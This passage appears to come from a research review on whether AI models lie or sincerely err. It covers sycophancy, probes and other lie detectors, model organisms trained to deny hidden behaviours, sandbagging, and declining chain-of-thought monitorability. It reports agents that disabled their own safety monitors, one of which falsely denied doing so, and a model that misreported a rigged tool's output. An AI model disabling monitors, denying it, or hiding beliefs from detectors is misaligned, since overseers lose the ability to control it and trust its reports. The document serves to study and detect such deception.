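To test whether the models were just trying to please the user, the researchers told them either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. In both cases, the models were told that the score depended only on correctness. The user's claim shifted the answers by about the same amount either way. A model that knew the right answer and was hiding it from the user should have given it to the grader, so this result counts against concealment.

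A model that keeps giving the same answer in front of a private grader may still be indifferent to the truth, because a habit of repeating whatever answer the prompt supports would also continue there. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot directly establish what a model thinks beyond what it says.

In their second experiment, the researchers studied two smaller open models. They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophantic answers and set those weights to zero. The models then gave in to users less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. The researchers then selected weights again, using only claims from reliable sources, and about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before. For comparison, repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap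 of 70% to 85%.

Agreeing with a mistaken user therefore appears to share some mechanism with learning from context. If learning from context changes what a model represents as true, some sycophantic answers could be sincere falsehoods. The weights alone can't show this, because the shared mechanism might affect how the model chooses an answer without changing whether it represents the claim as true. Running a truth probe on the same questions before and after the user makes the claim would test this more directly.

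The coupling also means that developers could make a model look more honest by making it less responsive to evidence. Opus 5 adopted the user's position in 21% of cases, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But it also accepted a credible source's position in only 27% of cases, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, and the source was right in half of these cases. Shapira and colleagues found that simple measures against sycophancy had a similar effect within a single model.

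Earlier research supports both interpretations. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a 2025 study that traced sycophancy to activity in late layers, where the model overrides facts it has learned. This is consistent with the model still representing the truth when it starts to compute its answer. The paper also describes another 2025 study, which found that models move further towards a user's belief than rational inference would justify. That seems more like a change in belief.

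Researchers can also follow the change during the reasoning. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), probes read the activations at the end of each sentence and predicted

log [P(correct answer) / P(user's wrong answer)]

This quantity is 0 when the model gives both answers the same probability, and it becomes negative as the model leans towards the user's answer. The probes explained 74% of its variation in the best case and 48% in the smallest model, so the activations carry information about how far the model is leaning at each step. But the quantity describes the answer the model is about to give, so a model that is about to agree with the user despite believing otherwise could produce the same reading as one that has been persuaded.

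A model's reasoning and its final answer don't have to change together. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) scores them separately in multimodal models, which process images as well as text. It counts a final answer as sycophantic if it moves away from the truth towards the user's wrong belief, even if the reasoning shows no sign of sycophancy. If the reasoning reaches the right conclusion but the answer sides with the user, it is hard to argue that the model reasoned itself into believing the answer.

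Sycophantic answers may also have several causes. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three hypothesised modes of sycophancy in 948 situations. A text-only classifier told them apart with 57.8% accuracy, while the activations separated them perfectly from layer 14 onwards. Perfect separation can be easy to achieve, as Frank's shuffled labels showed, but the modes also relied on different attention circuitry and responded most strongly to different inputs. A single verdict on whether sycophancy changes beliefs could therefore be wrong for many answers.

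A single probe may not work for all of them either. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) studies models that give a correct answer and retract it when the user disagrees, and finds a linear signal in heads that attend to the disagreement. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) finds no single direction strong enough to use before the model responds to such pushback. It also warns that a direction can look convincing if researchers test it only on the data they used to find it. The null result covers two small models and one reading position, so it doesn't show that giving in leaves no internal trace.

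### An agent that denied removing its monitor

In October 2026, OpenAI described two incidents in which its agents weakened systems meant to detect misbehaviour by AI models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the history of a workplace chat app, and took this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. The other was moving a program and removed its monitor to match a reference version, then told the user that it had not done so.

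OpenAI suggested that the behaviour could be what it calls "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company was still trying to determine whether the models were following instructions too zealously or specifically tended to evade monitoring. Neither account shows that reward during training caused the behaviour.

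The reading of the instructions and the false denial need separate explanations. Each possible effect of reward predicts something different about them:

| Effect of reward | Treating the instruction as permission | Denying the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | The agent represents the change as forbidden while arguing that it is allowed | It represents the monitor as removed, and denies this more often when admitting it would be costly |
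| Indifference | It accepts whatever reading lets it finish the task | It gives the same assurance whether or not it has removed a monitor |
| Changed belief | It represents the change as allowed, and applies the same reading when it has nothing to gain | It represents the monitor as still in place, and relies on it in later work |

It is more plausible that the agent changed its belief about whether automatic alerts were allowed than about whether the monitor had been removed. An instruction not to send messages leaves a little room to argue about automatic alerts, and Howe and Carroll's models stretched their principles in a similar way. But whether the monitor was still in the program was a matter of fact, and the agent had made the change itself. The agent could have sincerely believed the alerts were allowed and then lied about the monitor.

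The denial could also be an ordinary mistake. An agent that makes many changes might lose track of one and describe the result it expected. It should then correct itself when it looks at the program again. But an agent that had been concealing the removal might make the same correction when shown the code, so a later admission would not show what the agent believed when it first answered.

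## When a detector stays silent, was there a lie to find?

Suppose OpenAI's agent had denied removing the monitor and a lie detector had raised no alarm. We could not tell from that result alone whether the agent had lied and the detector missed it, or whether the agent did not believe its denial was false.

How much a missing alarm should change an investigator's mind depends on how often the detector catches real lies. Suppose the investigator already knows that a statement is false and misleading. With k, r and f as before, the probability that the model retained the truth, given that the detector didn't flag the statement, is

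k(1 − r) / (k(1 − r) + (1 − k)(1 − f))

Suppose a false statement has a 60% chance of being a lie, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of false statements that are not lies. If the detector catches 94% of lies, its silence lowers the probability of a lie from 60% to 8%. If it catches 40%, the probability falls only to 48%, and if it catches 5%, to 59%. The investigator therefore needs to know what share of lies the detector catches, but researchers can measure this only on false statements for which they already know that the model retained the truth.

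### Proving a belief is a form of lie detection

Cooney and colleagues describe the problem as a contest in which one team builds models that lie and another tries to detect the lies. The builders have to show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore use only lies that some method can already detect in at least one setting.

This can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and its written reasoning reveals the contrary belief in 60 of them. A probe catches 45 of those 60 and 10 of the other 40. Builders who check beliefs by reading the reasoning will keep only the 60 and measure a detection rate of 75%, when the true rate is 55%. Cooney and colleagues suggest that making a belief detectable by one method may also make it easier for other methods to detect, but the size of this effect is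 unknown.

Wrong labels can make a detector look worse than it is, because even a perfect detector will seem to miss a "lie" that the model believed. Cooney and colleagues checked a public test set in which a model answers questions about hazardous topics correctly under harmless wording and incorrectly under pressure. A second model disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. A wrong official answer doesn't necessarily make the label wrong, since whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much these errors affect published results.

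Checking a model's belief can also change that belief. Making the model start its reply with "The answer is" probably doesn't change its belief, but an opening that contains part of the answer could give the model a new one. Retraining a secretive model to be open carries the same risk if the training examples mention the secret.

EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, raised a similar concern. It suggests that current labelling methods make it hard, and perhaps impossible, to collect examples that are confidently known to be lies when only a model's internals could prove what the model believed.

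### What earlier test models had shown

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a behaviour they want to study. They judged that none of the seven came with strong enough evidence to support confident claims about what a model believes.

The creators of three of the families had checked only how the models behaved. Some of these models perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Without it, such a model might imitate a weaker one and not represent that it could do better. The creators of one set wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming).

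Other creators tried harder to rule out the possibility that their models respond by reflex, without representing the truth. One family of models gives hints about a secret word that never appears in the training data, and the hints identify the word uniquely. This suggests that the models represent the word, but they could also have learned which hints to give without representing it.

The best evidence came from models that deny knowing the user's gender but were trained to treat every user as male or every user as female. But when Cooney and colleagues asked these models new kinds of questions, one trained to treat users as female assumed they were male 23% of the time, and one trained to treat users as male did so only 49% of the time.

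Many of the earlier organisms use Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable at describing itself. Without any special training, it claimed to have each of four hidden behaviours in 17.5% to 20% of its answers to the relevant questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. One trained version had a hidden objective of exploiting biases in the models that score its answers. It falsely said that it had a secret objective to take over the world, and falsely denied that its training had taught it to exploit specific biases. A false denial from such a model could easily be a mistake rather than a lie.

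### Thirteen models that write down their secret

Cooney and colleagues therefore built new organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. They trained a separate version of each model for each of seven hidden behaviours, then dropped one version that didn't lie consistently, which left 13. In two of the behaviours, the model assumes the user's gender. In another, it answers maths questions wrongly in English but normally in other languages. The remaining four include inventing citations about AI safety and subtly promoting the model over its rivals.

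For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the secret and collected the model's reasoning and answers on about 2,000 questions. Another model made small corrections to these responses. The researchers then removed the system prompt and trained the original model to reproduce the corrected responses. The trained models mention the secret in their chain of thought but deny it in their answers. The researchers discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

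This training shaped the reasoning too, so the model might merely have learned to write sentences such as "I know the user is female". To check, Cooney and colleagues tested whether the secret affected tasks unlike those in training. In one, a user asked for a French translation of a short account of going to a bakery. The model trained to treat users as female used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente" and gave the user's gender as its reason.

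Across all the new gender questions, the organisms based on Qwen 3.5 showed the intended behaviour 60% of the time on average, and those based on Qwen 3.6 did so 78% of the time. Even a model with a firm belief might not reach 100%, because some questions have a good answer that doesn't depend on gender. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

This is better evidence than the written reasoning alone, because the model also uses the belief. But a translation shows only what the model believed while translating. The main evidence for what it believed during the denial is still the written reasoning, which the training shaped directly.

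### How the detectors did

Cooney and colleagues compared three detectors on these organisms with the same detectors on prompted lies. Besides their own follow-up probe and the deception probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, they tested a classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a statement and uses the probabilities of the answers. The medians were:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
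|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest statements it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. A detector that flags 5% of lies and 1% of honest statements scores 0.52. The deception probe had an AUROC of 0.75, so it still tended to score lies above honest answers, but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary responses didn't separate them.

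The researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in a system prompt to test whether the training or the kind of lie caused the drop. The follow-up probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85 on these lies, while the other two detectors stayed near 0.5. So those two don't work on this kind of lie at all, whereas the follow-up probe fails only when the secret comes from training. A model can read a secret directly from its prompt, but has to retrieve a trained one from its weights. Perhaps the trained model didn't fully retrieve the secret while denying it, or represented it in a form the probe couldn't read.

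Cooney and colleagues also tested a fourth detector, another model that read each transcript, including the chain of thought, and judged whether the organism had lied. It scored 0.82, much better than the other three, partly because the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning showed the organism's belief.

The judge's results on prompted lies also show how much it relies on written reasoning. It scored 0.87 on Qwen3-8B but 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering. A general capability index rates the two models about equally.

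### A retest with a stronger probe

Hollinsworth and colleagues retested the seven Qwen 3.6 organisms and added their Bird Labs model. They asked each organism about its own secret and about secrets it didn't have, then tested whether their most flexible probe could separate the false denials from the true ones. Before each probe reading, they removed the chain of thought and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?"

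They compared the probe with two other methods. Self-report uses the probabilities the organism gives to admitting or denying that it was untruthful. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations without seeing the text they came from. The table gives AUROC, and the share of lies each method caught with false alarms at no more than 2%:

| Organism's secret | AUROC, probe | AUROC, self-report | Caught by probe | Caught by self-report | Caught by oracle |
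|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% | 42% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% | 13% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% | 31% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% | 44% |
| Treats the user as female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% | 92% |
| Treats the user as male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% | 88% |
| Underperforms at maths | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% | 6% |
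| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% | 99% |

The probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight organisms, 81% and 83% on the gender pair, and 63% on the maths underperformer. Much of the apparent contradiction with the earlier failure comes from how each study measured success.

Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy requires a threshold. On the seven organisms that both studies used, the new probe caught a median of 37% of lies at a false-alarm rate of about 2%, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. This is close to the 0.65 that Cooney and colleagues got from their follow-up probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set each threshold using the organism's own honest denials, which an auditor investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't have.

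The samples differed too. Both studies kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the secret, but Hollinsworth and colleagues also removed honest denials flagged by a chain-of-thought monitor. For honest answers, Hollinsworth and colleagues used denials of other organisms' secrets, while Cooney and colleagues used answers to control questions, such as whether the model knew the user's age. Cooney and colleagues also averaged over both Qwen versions, and the Qwen 3.5 gender organisms had shown weaker signs of the belief.

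The new probe is still better at ranking lies. With the chain of thought left in place, its median AUROC on the seven organisms was 0.94, against 0.75 for the earlier follow-up probe. Simpler probes that were trained on the same large dataset but read only one layer at the last token reached between 0.74 and 0.86, so much of the improvement seems to come from reading several layers and tokens. On the maths underperformer, however, the new probe scored 0.70, slightly below the earlier probe's score of about 0.74.

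Leaving the reasoning in place also raised the result for the gender pair to 0.95. This may be because the transcript then contains a sentence stating the user's gender, and the denial contradicts it.

### Why asking the model worked about as well

Across the eight organisms, self-report had a median AUROC of 91.3% and the probe 90.8%. This is surprising, because the researchers had trained these models to deny their secrets. But the method doesn't need the model to confess. Its score is

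log p(No) − log p(Yes)

where "No" would admit that the previous answer was untruthful. Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 0.03 after a lie and 0.001 after an honest denial. It would almost always answer "Yes", but the scores are about −3.5 and −6.9, so the lie still ranks higher. The training taught the models what to say about their secrets without removing this difference.

Both methods also depend on what the model represents after the denial, so they should agree wherever the probe reads that information well. Self-report has the advantage of using the model's own learned connections for turning internal information into an answer.

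Comparing methods can help explain why one of them raised no alarm. The probe missed 75% of the lies from the organism that treats users as male, but the oracle caught 88% of them, so it must have caught most of those the probe missed. The activations evidently contained something that separated these lies from honest answers, and the probe did not detect it.

The difference might partly reflect the topic, since the lies are all about gender and the honest denials are about other things. In a stricter test with Bird Labs, the probe separated a denial by a model that had the goal from the same denial by a model that didn't, with an AUROC of 99.5%.

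### The model that underperforms at maths

Of the maths underperformer's 282 false denials, the probe caught 13, self-report 16 and the oracle 18. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the organism may not believe it has the secret in this context. The agreement between the three methods makes that more plausible, but they all read the same transcript without its reasoning, so they could all have missed the same lies for the same reason.

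The organism's reasoning suggests the opposite, because it mentions the secret just before each denial. Hollinsworth and colleagues noticed that this organism tends to write "I am trained to" underperform, whereas the other organisms write that they do or know something. They speculate that this wording may confuse the probe. The model could also have learned to recite the wording without it affecting what the model represents about its own behaviour.

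The transfer test doesn't resolve this. In 94% of cases, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming while solving a new problem. A question about whether they underperform gives them no maths to do, so it might not trigger the habit.

Hollinsworth and colleagues then put an example of the behaviour into the conversation by having the organism answer a maths question and asking about its secret in the next turn. The probe's AUROC rose from 63% to 93%. It also rose for the other seven organisms, but by less.

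They conclude that the probe can detect false denials from every organism in at least some settings. But the example may have created the model's belief that it underperforms instead of revealing it. After the model gives a wrong answer to a question it can solve, its context contains evidence that it underperforms. A denial that would have been sincere or reflexive without the example could then be a lie.

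The example also adds a false answer to the transcripts with lies, and the probe may partly respond to that. In the honest comparisons, the earlier question came from another organism's area, so it shouldn't have triggered the secret behaviour. Researchers could control for this by inserting an equally wrong maths answer before an honest denial. If the probe's score rose there too, the improvement would be weaker evidence about the organism's belief.

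It would be more informative to test whether the organism uses the belief when it isn't asked about it. For example, researchers could ask the organism whether an engineer should send it an important calculation in English or Spanish. If it recommended Spanish based on its own poor performance in English, it would be using the belief without having any maths to solve.

### A quarter of the labels changed

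Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) met the same problem on a larger scale in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings designed to produce lies. They typically looked for a conflict between a model's neutral answer and its answer under pressure.

When GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with full information about each case, about 25% of the labels changed. The figure was 46% for "self-sycophancy", where a model favours text because it supposedly wrote it. Some original labels counted any move towards the suggested answer as sycophancy, although models sometimes change their answers at random.

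The new labels may also be wrong. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of the examples in each category, and no category had more than ten examples. Its instructions also counted omissions and misleading true statements as lies, although neither is a lie if lying means saying something you believe is false.

Hopkins and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 models to classify their own transcripts by answering questions such as "Did you lie?" These detectors are finetuned language models, not probes on activations. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, barely better than asking the model without the training.

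The detectors transferred mainly between similar settings. One trained on models that denied being able to do a task with text characters also worked on models that deliberately played chess badly. Both settings involve claiming or faking an inability. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play.

### Three explanations for the failure

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may have no access to the cause of its answer. In one setting, the model learned from examples that a star marks the correct option. It then chose a wrong answer that was starred, claiming that a graph is the best way to record data about fish, and justified the choice without mentioning the star. If the part of the model that writes the justification has no information about the star's influence, the justification is a sincere error.

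Their evidence is that models detected lies better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than when asked about themselves. This is weak support because the same model reads the same conversation either way. A lack of private access should remove any advantage from asking the model about itself, but it shouldn't make detection worse. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model asked about itself may stay in character or persist in the lie, which explains the difference better.

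A lack of access can't explain the failures on deliberate underperformance either. In the chess setting, the prompt includes a warning that the model will be shut down if its rating gets too high, so the likely cause of a bad move is visible there. Yet detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost entirely failed to detect underperformance.

Some labelled lies may have been reflexes. Hopkins and colleagues cite the 46% of self-sycophancy labels that changed, but labels would also change if the model's answers varied at random. A better test keeps the cue and removes the benefit of deceiving anyone, as Shapira and colleagues did with their independent grader. Even then, a model that still gives the false answer may be acting by reflex, or the user may have persuaded it that the answer is true.

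Finally, the pressure may have changed the model's belief, but this is unlikely to explain most of the failures on factual role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a prompted role hardly changes what a model represents as true about established facts. Hopkins and colleagues' example of a changed belief is a model that plays a company's spokesperson and blames a drug recall on faulty packaging. But in the transcript they print, the model had been told in the system prompt that the real concern was contamination and that the manager wanted to focus on packaging.

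The failure may not require any of these explanations. Even if every label were correct, a detector could reach 0.95 by learning what each setting looks like, because that is enough to succeed on the training data. It would then fail on new settings even though the models still represented the truth in all of them. Low transfer therefore doesn't show that the missed statements weren't lies.

High accuracy doesn't prove that the detected statements were lies, either. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, detected lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 from simple prompts, but a detector can do well without information about the speaker's beliefs.

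EleutherAI demonstrated this with 120 trivia questions, 60 that Gemma 3 27B had consistently answered correctly and 60 that it had consistently answered incorrectly. They paired every question with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Three judge models still separated the questions Gemma could answer from those it couldn't, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. A judge's own ability to answer a question was an even better predictor of whether Gemma could, with an AUROC of about 0.82. The judges had apparently used their own knowledge as a guide to Gemma's.

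### Reasoning is becoming weaker evidence

The best check available to Cooney and colleagues was the chain of thought, which may not remain useful for long. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

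Models can now solve harder problems without writing anything down. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes a test of this using maths problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for previously tested models. Models have also become better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

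The trend seems likely to continue. Pachocki (2026) reports in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that as models learn to predict text better during initial training, they also get better at reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes.

A chain of thought that states a hidden belief would still be useful evidence, especially if nobody had trained the model to write it. But researchers who accept only written beliefs as evidence would test detectors on a shrinking and less typical share of lies. If a model can do 40 minutes' worth of maths without writing it down, it could probably also take a hidden goal into account without mentioning it.

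## Detecting deception when the truth is not represented

If a model writes a false safety report about a valve but doesn't represent the report as false, even a perfect reading of its beliefs will miss the problem. An engineer deciding whether to open the valve still needs to know whether it will hold. Investigators can compare the report with the facts, with the model's answers in other contexts, or with an earlier version of the model. They can also look for what caused the model to make the statement and what purpose the statement might serve. Each method fails in some cases, and which one is worth trying depends on why the model doesn't represent the truth.

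### Checking the claim itself

In the invented safety report, four models wrote that a valve was safe at 40 bar. A pressure test would show that all four were wrong, including the model that learned the figure from false documents and the one that wrote the sentence by reflex.

The test doesn't depend on what the models believed, so k, the share of deceptive statements with retained truth, drops out of the calculation. Let a be the share of deceptive statements for which evidence is available, and q the share of those that the checker judges correctly. Then

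recall = a · q

With a = 0.8 and q = 0.9, the check catches 72% of deceptive statements at any value of k. The lie detector caught 57.4% of them at k = 0.6 but would catch only 19.8% at k = 0.2.

Some claims are very easy to check. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles that a short program can solve. In one puzzle, Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres, Brenda Torres can contact Brandon Rivera, and Anna Nguyen can contact Alice White. Contacts can be chained but don't run backwards, and no others exist. Lucy can therefore reach Brandon but not Alice. The names are invented, so a model can't answer from memory.

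Most reports are harder to judge, and training can make them harder still. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, RLHF lowered q for wrong programs from about 0.70 to 0.52. A checker may also share the model's mistake. If developers have a second copy of the model review the valve report, both copies may have learned the wrong pressure from the same documents.

Whether an investigator notices a deception also depends on which claim they check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. An investigator who checked only the arithmetic would have accepted this answer, and would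 have had to read the tool's log to notice that the model had misreported the tool's result.

Claims about a model's own goals are the hardest to check, because no instrument measures those goals directly. An auditor would have to watch what the model does in many situations. Even a check that proves a statement false doesn't show whether the model lied or made an honest error, and developers need to know which before they can fix the cause.

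### Asking again in another context

An investigator with no outside evidence can ask a model the same question in two contexts and compare the answers. If the model that argued itself from 25 bar up to 40 did so to avoid a costly delay, it should return to 25 when the delay isn't mentioned. A model that writes "safe" on every valve form may answer correctly when asked the same question in an ordinary message.

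Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, made this comparison with three small open models. They asked multiple-choice questions without a hint, then repeated each question with a hint towards every option in turn. If a model chose A without a hint, they classified its later answers like this:

| Hint | Answer with the hint | Category |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | Motivated |
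| B | A | Resistant |
| A | A | Aligned |

The models rarely switched to an option that the hint hadn't suggested, so random variation probably explains few of the changes. Hints worked best when the conversation already contained an assistant message with the suggested answer and the user asked the model to explain it. The models followed hints least often on algebra problems and more often on common-sense questions.

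Wu and colleagues object to studies that assume a model's answer to a neutral prompt is honest. If the answer changes in another context, that shows only that the context mattered. The model might have a bias that no prompt supplied, which would distort the neutral answer too. Wu and colleagues instead follow a hard question with an easier one in the same conversation. The model first decides whether the person at one end of a long chain of contacts can reach the person at the other end when one link is missing. It then answers the same question about a shorter part of the chain that includes the missing link. Their Deceptive Behavior Score is the probability that the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right, averaged over two opposite wordings.

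This inconsistency appeared in stronger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, when the chains reached about 20 people, and in the weaker phi-4 at 5 people. But a student who can multiply 7 by 8 and gets 7,316 by 8,452 wrong isn't lying about the second answer. Wu and colleagues accept that their score can't distinguish deception from guessing when a problem is too long for the model.

Asking the model again in a new context does not help if training has changed its weights so that it gives the false answer there too. The model trained on the Kansas documents, for example, gives the false result even in neutral contexts. The new context may also be the wrong one, since a denial can depend on which customer the model is talking to. Or it may supply a belief the model lacked before, as the worked maths example may have done for the underperforming model organism.

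### Comparing the model with an earlier version

If training has changed a model's weights, developers can ask the same question of the version they saved before training. The original Llama had learned that Kansas voters rejected the amendment, so its answer would differ from the retrained model's and reveal the falsehood. However, the auditor would have to think to ask about Kansas.

Julian Minder and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require a suspicion to start from. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, they ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through a model before and after finetuning and calculated

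d = average of (h_after − h_before)

for each of the first five tokens, using activations from a middle layer. The web text had nothing to do with the finetuning, yet d often revealed its subject.

They read d in two ways. First, they inserted it into a short prompt that makes the model name related words. For a model trained on the false cake documents, these words included "culinary" and the Korean word for art. Second, they added a multiple of d to the model's activations while it wrote. When asked for a short joke, a model trained on risky financial advice then began with "Triple the risk to make returns?"

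The researchers then gave these readings to an AI agent and let it ask the models five questions. It identified the broad subject of the finetuning in 91% of 33 test models, while an agent that could only chat with the models reached 39% with 50 questions. The first agent still reached 82% without asking any questions.

For the models with implanted falsehoods, though, the agent only had to name the subject to count as successful. From one set of readings, it correctly concluded that the cake model had been finetuned on technical culinary instruction. An auditor would learn from this where to start checking facts, but not that 450°F is the wrong temperature, and accurate documents about baking would presumably produce similar readings. Probes trained on other implanted falsehoods could narrow the search, though they did poorly on recent events.

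Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training document is about the same subject, so the model can improve its predictions by always representing that subject. They tested this by replacing the finetuned models' activations along d with those of the original model. This made the finetuned models worse at predicting their training documents and made two of the three better at predicting ordinary text.

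More varied training data should therefore weaken the trace, and it did. Adding one web page for every ten documents reduced it substantially, and with equal numbers of web pages and documents, the agents no longer averaged more than 2 out of 5, the score for naming the subject. Slocum and colleagues used this equal mixture to implant their 24 claims. The mixing experiments used much smaller models, so the trace might persist in a larger one, but an auditor shouldn't count on it. In a small Llama model, even a little web text removed the trace, although the false beliefs also became weaker.

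Broad training, like the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot, left little or no trace. The method is therefore weakest at detecting a false belief that a model picked up from the varied data of ordinary training, which is probably the more common case outside laboratories. It also can't detect a belief that exists only in one conversation, because a conversation doesn't change the weights. Nor can it detect a belief that every saved version already had.

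### Looking for what caused the answer

A model that has persuaded itself that a valve is safe may represent the claim as true, even though the cost of a delay led it to that conclusion. If investigators can detect that influence, they don't need to find a belief that the valve is unsafe.

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to do this, using their pairs of hinted and unhinted answers as labels. For two of the three kinds of hint, they removed every response whose reasoning contained words such as "hint" or "expert", so that the probes had to detect an unstated influence. They compared the probes with GPT-5 nano, a small model that was given the prompt, the whole chain of thought and the answer.

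| When the probe reads | What it separates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | Motivated answers from all others | AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 |
| Before any reasoning | Motivated answers from aligned ones | About as good as GPT-5 nano |
| After the reasoning | Motivated answers from aligned ones | Better than GPT-5 nano, though only slightly on Llama |

A stronger monitor might have closed the gap. Still, a probe did as well as GPT-5 nano before there was any reasoning to read. In many of these cases, the chain of thought probably justified an answer that the model was already likely to give.

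The early reading may also help show whether the model represented the truth in the first place. Before the reasoning starts, the probe has to separate hints that will overturn the model's own answer from hints that agree with it. The activations might represent the conflict between the model's answer and the hinted one. If so, a model that started out right would still represent the truth at that point and might lose it later. Or the activations might only reflect that the question is difficult for the model and that it is easily swayed. Running a truth probe at the same token would help distinguish these two possibilities.

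Finding information in a model also does not show that the information influenced its answer. At the end of the reasoning, another set of probes could identify the hinted option with more than 86% accuracy in Qwen and Gemma, even where the model had rejected the hint. In one setting with Qwen, accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance level of 25% in the middle, and 95% near the end. Qwen apparently processed the hint again as it approached its answer, but it might have done so as part of rejecting it.

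Finding that a hint influenced an answer also doesn't show that the answer is false. The hints pointed to every option, including the correct one, so some of them must have moved a model from a wrong answer to the right one. The researchers also wrote these hints explicitly into the prompt, where they could be deleted for comparison. A preference that a model learned through reward, like those in Howe and Carroll's experiments, has no such sentence to delete.

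Researchers can also trace how a model reached a single answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a pair of models, which they call a natural language autoencoder. One model describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. When they applied it to the rigged arithmetic problem, the descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. References to deception appeared at the misreported number but not before it. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

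They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 contributed more than one for numbers ending in 92. A truth probe could at best have found that the report conflicted with the log, whereas the graph also offers an explanation for the conflict.

An even better test is to change the suspected cause and see whether the answer changes. In another experiment, the same researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, with a line of code in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the text description of an activation in the system prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the second model to turn the edit into a change in activations. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did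 after a random change. The method requires someone to guess the cause first, and it takes too much work to run on every answer.

### Errors that favour one side

If a model is biased in many small ways, no single answer may look suspicious. Suppose an auditor checks a chatbot's comparisons between its developer's products and those of a rival and finds 100 factual errors. Honest errors should favour each company about equally often, but 70 of them favour the developer. The usual test statistic is

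z = (70 − 50) / √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 20 / 5 = 4

If errors were equally likely to go either way, a result at least this lopsided in the developer's favour would occur about once in 25,000 samples. The auditor can conclude that the errors are biased without knowing what the model believed about any of them.

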